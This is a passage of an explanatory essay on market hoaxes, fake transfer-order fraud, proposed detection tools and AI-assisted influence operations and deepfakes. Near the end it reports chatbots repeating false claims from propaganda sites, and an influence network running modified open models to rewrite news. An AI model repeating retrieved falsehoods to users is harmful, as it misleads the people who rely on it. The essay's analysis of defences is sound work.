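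|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehaven Coal (Australia) | 7 January 2013 | Press release | 23 minutes | Political: environmental activism |
| US market, through AP | 23 April 2013 | Tweet | 2 minutes | Political: Syrian conflict |
| G4S (UK) | 11 November 2014 | Email and copied website | About 30 minutes | Political: activism |
| Avon (US) | 14 May 2015 | Takeover bid filed with the US regulator | 25 minutes | Economic: damage to image, speculation |
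| Fitbit (US) | 9 November 2016 | Takeover bid filed with the US regulator | About 30 minutes | Economic and activist |
| Vinci (France) | 22 November 2016 | Press release | 8 minutes | Economic: speculation |

Four of the six cases lasted more than twenty minutes, long enough for someone to make a phone call. Even at Bloomberg, a colleague with a good memory raised the alarm within two minutes of the first headline. The correction was slower, coming four minutes after the spokesman's denial. Berthier's argument is much stronger for the AP tweet, which did its damage in two minutes.

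The list also includes cases that don't quite fit his definition. A hoaxcrash is supposed to make a share price crash, but the false takeover bids for Avon and Fitbit made their prices rise. The profits can be tiny. American regulators found that the man behind the false Fitbit filing had made about 3,100 dollars.

### One employee instead of a market

In fake transfer order fraud, a fraudster poses as an executive, or as a supplier with a new bank account, and persuades a single employee in the accounts department to pay. Berthier groups this fraud with the hoaxcrash because both depend on human weakness and a "cognitive lure", a set of false data that the victim takes for a real situation. The fraud fits his theory of value well, since an email ordering an urgent transfer is worth nothing to almost everyone but may be worth a million euros when it reaches the one person who can authorise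 the payment.

Laurier and colleagues describe how the forgers in the Vinci hoax used alarming news about a well-known company to create urgency, so that journalists would hurry through their checks. A fraudster who poses as a chief executive with a secret deal to close that afternoon puts much the same pressure on an accountant.

Berthier's slides, from around 2018, list 2,300 complaints by French companies since 2013 and more than 500 million euros in losses, or about 217,000 euros per complaint. At about the same time, Laurier and colleagues thought that the fraud had peaked, because finance departments had learned to recognise it, and that criminals would move on to deceiving shareholders. In the United States, however, the FBI, which calls this family of frauds "business email compromise", recorded about 1.3 billion dollars in losses in 2018 and 2.77 billion from 21,442 complaints in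 2024. Better reporting may explain some of that increase, but the fraud does not appear to have declined there.

France has had other large cases since then. In February 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the break-up of a gang that had taken 38 million euros from a Paris property developer within days. That is nearly six times what the Vinci hoax cost the investors who sold. Vinci's share price rebounded when the hoax was exposed, but discovering a fraudulent transfer doesn't by itself return the money.

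Telephoning the supposed sender before paying protects the company only if the employee uses a number that the company already had. The false Vinci release included a mobile number for a press contact, and Laurier and colleagues report that when journalists rang it, someone answered and discussed the news.

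## Influence operations, deepfakes and automatic detection

Around 2018 Berthier proposed a remedy for hoaxcrashes and payment fraud. He called the project Aletheion, gave it the slogan "detect the false, secure the true", and presented it in slides that carry the code of a European Union research call. His argument that only an algorithm can respond in time to a hoaxcrash comes from the same slides, in which Berthier proposes three tools:

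- **HoaxDetect**, for financial news agencies such as Bloomberg and Reuters, would compare the text and metadata of an incoming release with a database of hoax scenarios, contexts and actors. It would then calculate a truthfulness index, and a low score would set off an automatic alert.
- **HoaxBlock**, for listed companies, would distribute their press releases through a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards.
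- **FOVIDetect**, for accounts departments, would score how closely each incoming email resembled a fake transfer order. In case of doubt it would raise an alert and ask for confirmation.

The argument about time doesn't fit these tools well. The five to seven minutes he allows for a hoaxcrash begin when a headline reaches traders, but HoaxDetect would work earlier, while the release was still in the agency's inbox. At that stage, the only time pressure comes from competition between agencies. Speed matters much more for a tool that acts after publication, such as the automatic trading halts the AMF wanted to strengthen. Those halts are also algorithmic, and they don't have to judge whether the news is true.

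Berthier was also promoting a product. He wanted Aletheion to become the French and then the European leader in detecting fictitious data, but he reports no tests in his slides. The English version of HoaxDetect was unfinished, and the English FOVIDetect still had to be derived from it. The project has left no obvious public trace since then, and Berthier's author page at Atlantico, a French news site, doesn't mention it.

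A simpler bank check can now detect some of the fraud that FOVIDetect targets. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. This can expose a fraudster who has put his own account number on a supplier's invoice, without any analysis of language, though a hurried employee can still ignore the warning.

### True claims and genuine senders

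"Truthfulness index" is a misleading name for what HoaxDetect would calculate. Comparing a release with known hoaxes measures how much it resembles them, and the software would have had no way to look into Vinci's accounts. HoaxBlock would check something different again, namely who issued the release. A claim can pass one check and fail the other:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sender | An ordinary press release | The accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that in 2020 admitted that 1.9 billion euros probably did not exist |
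| False sender | Real Democratic Party documents, which Russian intelligence officers published in 2016 as "Guccifer 2.0", an invented hacker | The forged Vinci release |

HoaxBlock would help only against impersonation. It could have stopped the Vinci forgery if news agencies had refused every unsigned release, but an ordinary digital signature would have done that too. The blockchain would mainly add a dated public record, which is useful if a company later denies having published something. Wirecard could still have certified its own false accounts. Someone who stole a company's signing key, as the Syrian Electronic Army stole AP's password, could certify a false release and make it more convincing.

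### Why rare hoaxes are hard to flag

Suppose a news agency receives 250,000 company releases a year, or 1,000 per working day, and two of them are hoaxes. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented. If *r* is the share of releases that are hoaxes, *h* the share of hoaxes that the software catches and *f* the share of genuine releases that it wrongly flags, then the chance that an alarm is right is

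*hr* / (*hr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

| Setting | Hoaxes caught per year, on average | False alarms per year | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: *h* = 95%, *f* = 1% | 1.9 | 2,500 | 1 in 1,317 |
| Cautious: *h* = 60%, *f* = 0.01% | 1.2 | 25 | 1 in 22 |
| Sensitive, but only when the sender's address is also unfamiliar | 1.9 | 125 | 1 in 67 |

The last row assumes that every hoax comes from an unfamiliar address, that 5% of genuine releases do, and that the two warning signs are independent among genuine releases.

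Even the sensitive setting produces only ten false alarms a day, which a large newsroom could check by phone. The greater danger is that journalists would stop taking the alarms seriously after the first few hundred. The third setting is a large improvement, but it requires companies to register their addresses, which Vinci had not done. It would also miss any hoax from a hacked account.

False alarms would do more harm if the software published its alerts. Investors might buy a share because a machine had wrongly labelled a genuine profit warning as a hoax. HoaxDetect would therefore be safer if it held back a headline until somebody had telephoned the company. FOVIDetect comes closer to this design, since after a false alarm the accountant only has to ask for one confirmation, although that request has to go through a channel the fraudster doesn't control.

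### From automated accounts to deepfakes

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a population believes or does, often with its source hidden. In 2018, the French foreign ministry's *Les manipulations de l'information* distinguished recent operations from older propaganda by their massive, systematic and often artificial spread. Much of that spread came from automated accounts, which a program runs to post and share content. Crude networks of these accounts are fairly easy to find because hundreds of them post the same words at the same moment.

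Language models remove the repeated wording and can also write the publications that the accounts link to. On 4 February 2026, a fake copy of the France-Soir website published an article accusing President Macron of links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, under the name of a *Le Parisien* journalist who hadn't written it. VIGINUM, the French state service that monitors foreign manipulation online, attributed the operation "with very high confidence" to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, with support from the CopyCop network. According to Deschamps (2026), in *La désinformation assistée par IA ?*, X accounts that were very probably paid helped the story reach about 1.1 million views.

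The CopyCop network created at least 141 fake French news sites between February and June 2025. Deschamps cites the security company Recorded Future, which found that the sites publish real press articles rewritten by "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an openly available AI model that the network runs on its own machines. The network keeps the sites in reserve until an operator needs one. This is a fictitious data architecture in Berthier's sense, and it resembles Newscaster's site of copied articles, differing mostly in the amount of labour involved.

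Other operators also use AI to maintain false content. Atlantico's *La guerre cognitive menée par la Russie contre l'Occident* (2026) describes 73 leaked documents, authenticated by Bloomberg, from a Russian agency under sanctions. The agency made false Wikipedia pages and used AI to keep them "alive".

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to imitate a real person or event. In March 2022, hackers put one on the website of a Ukrainian television channel, showing President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was clumsy, and Zelensky answered with a real video almost at once. Two years later, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received an email from someone posing as the finance director. The email made him suspicious, but a video call with deepfakes of the director and other colleagues reassured him, and he paid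 the fraudsters about 25 million dollars. FOVIDetect might have flagged the email, but it could not have assessed the call.

In the Aletheion slides, Berthier writes that detectors of false text would "certainly" have to extend to images and video. He expects automatic detection to become a priority for states, and cites a programme on the subject that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had launched in late 2016.

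### Detectors and marks of origin

Detectors of fake images and video often fail on material unlike their training data. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), using fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024. On a standard accuracy measure, the best open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but still worse than the researchers' estimate for human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to any particular product today. Forgers can still switch to a new generator before detectors have been trained to recognise its flaws.

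The French defence ministry planned for that problem when it ran a competition for detectors of falsified images. Its *Dossier de candidature Défi Cyber « détection d'images falsifiées ou générées »* requires entrants to explain how they will keep up with new tools for making fakes, and lets them include manual analysis after the automatic stage.

Ordinary viewers are no substitute for automatic detection. CNRS News' *Algorithms to Detect Hoaxes* (2017) cites research from 2006 in which people were not much better than chance at detecting deception. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. People can check a video more effectively by finding the original recording or calling the supposed speaker than by looking at it more closely.

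Provenance marking, like HoaxBlock, certifies what is genuine, or at least where a file came from. The main standard, C2PA, attaches signed data to a file to record which camera or program made it and how it was edited. Several camera makers support the standard, Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached such data to every photograph since 2025, and OpenAI attaches it to generated images. Google also hides a watermark in the output of its generators, and by May 2025 it had marked more than ten billion items.

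The marks often disappear before anyone sees them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken.

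Laratte's *Deepfake* explains that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Act requires companies to mark what their generators produce, from August 2026 under its original timetable. But CopyCop runs its own modified models and has no reason to comply, so marking will mostly identify honest content while unmarked files are common. A missing mark will become suspicious only when nearly all genuine files carry one, which is still far off.

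### Whether the operations change minds

French institutions mostly describe the danger as growing. The Académie des technologies (2026) writes that deepfakes, automated content and saturation make false information proliferate and leave the usual countermeasures "largely ineffective". In June 2026, after meeting the political parties, the prime minister warned of "heavy threats" of interference in the 2027 presidential election, according to franceinfo's *Sébastien Lecornu évoque des "menaces lourdes" d'ingérences sur la présidentielle* (2026). *Des cartes sans destination ?* (2026), a report by the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, adds that operations no longer clearly separate technical attacks from manipulation.

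In the summer of 2026, pro-Russian operators targeted Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal with the first fakes of the 2027 campaign. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reports that the press covered the fakes widely but that very few internet users saw them directly. In August, in Atlantico's *Désinformation* (2026), Berthier and Anthony Poncier discussed whether such campaigns influence voters.

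The best direct study covers an older campaign, the one Russian accounts ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Russian posts that had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users received 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But they looked at only one platform and didn't measure the effect of the stolen Democratic emails, which reached far more people through ordinary news coverage.

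AI has so far changed the supply of propaganda more clearly than its effect. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with Russian ties, before and after its operators began using a language model. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Producing propaganda of equal quality at lower cost helps the operator, but the propaganda has an effect only if people read it.

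Conversation may be more powerful. In experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. But the participants had agreed to talk with an AI about politics, whereas a hidden operation would first have to get people into such conversations.

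Romania provides the strongest evidence that influence operations matter. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved, but it contributed to the cancellation of an election, so counting changed opinions can understate the damage. SKEMA Publika's *Information warfare* argues that establishing effects takes studies of how people receive the messages and what they then do, not just analysis of the narratives.

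Influence operations now reach chatbots as well as people. Warin (2025), in *How AI is affecting quality of factual information*, cites tests by the rating company NewsGuard in which leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer, which probably explains part of the rise. If we apply Berthier's account of value, an article on one of CopyCop's dormant sites is worth almost nothing while nobody visits, but it becomes valuable if a chatbot retrieves it and repeats it to thousands of users.

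### People, platforms and the state

Volume is a strong argument for automated detection, because no team can read 141 news sites every day along with all the accounts that share their links. Software is also good at finding coordination, such as a group of accounts that always share the same obscure site within a minute of each other. This works even when every post is worded differently, and without judging whether the posts are true.

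French law defines foreign digital interference by both behaviour and content. Under the definition given in VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*, a foreign actor must be involved, directly or indirectly. The spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. The claims must be plainly false or misleading and liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests. Software can help most with assessing the spread, while the other conditions need analysts. A leak of genuine emails might not meet the definition, however damaging.

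VIGINUM is part of a larger apparatus. The Assemblée nationale describes a committee through which ministries coordinate their responses, and says the armed forces have widened their doctrine from online influence operations to influence in general. A 2018 law also lets judges order platforms to stop the spread of false claims during the three months before a national election. Judges must decide within 48 hours, which is too slow for a hoaxcrash but may be fast enough for a rumour that circulates for weeks.

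Platform rules can target the sender of a message without judging whether the message is true. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly because anybody could buy the blue tick that users took for proof of identity. The Act also obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. But such rules depend on enforcement and don't cover a false site that an influence operation hosts on its own server.

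Education reaches people wherever they read. The French state publishes teaching material such as Chemins de mémoire's *Gagner la guerre avant la guerre* (2023). In *Factoscope*, Grépinet describes a French-language portal that combines fact-checking with media education and has 38 partners in 16 countries. The measured benefits are modest. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, and the viewers became about 5% better at recognising them. Teaching general suspicion can also make people distrust real material. Barthelemy (2025) reports research on the war in Ukraine in which people took real videos for deepfakes, a mistake that could help politicians dismiss genuine footage of themselves as fake.

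Human fact-checkers can find out whether a claim is true, which none of the detectors can do. But they are slow, and their corrections may also spread the lie. RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) reports that some people consider it counterproductive to publicise the fakes about candidates. That objection is reasonable when hardly anyone has seen a fake, because most voters may then learn of it from the denial. Silence is much harder to defend when a story already has a million views.
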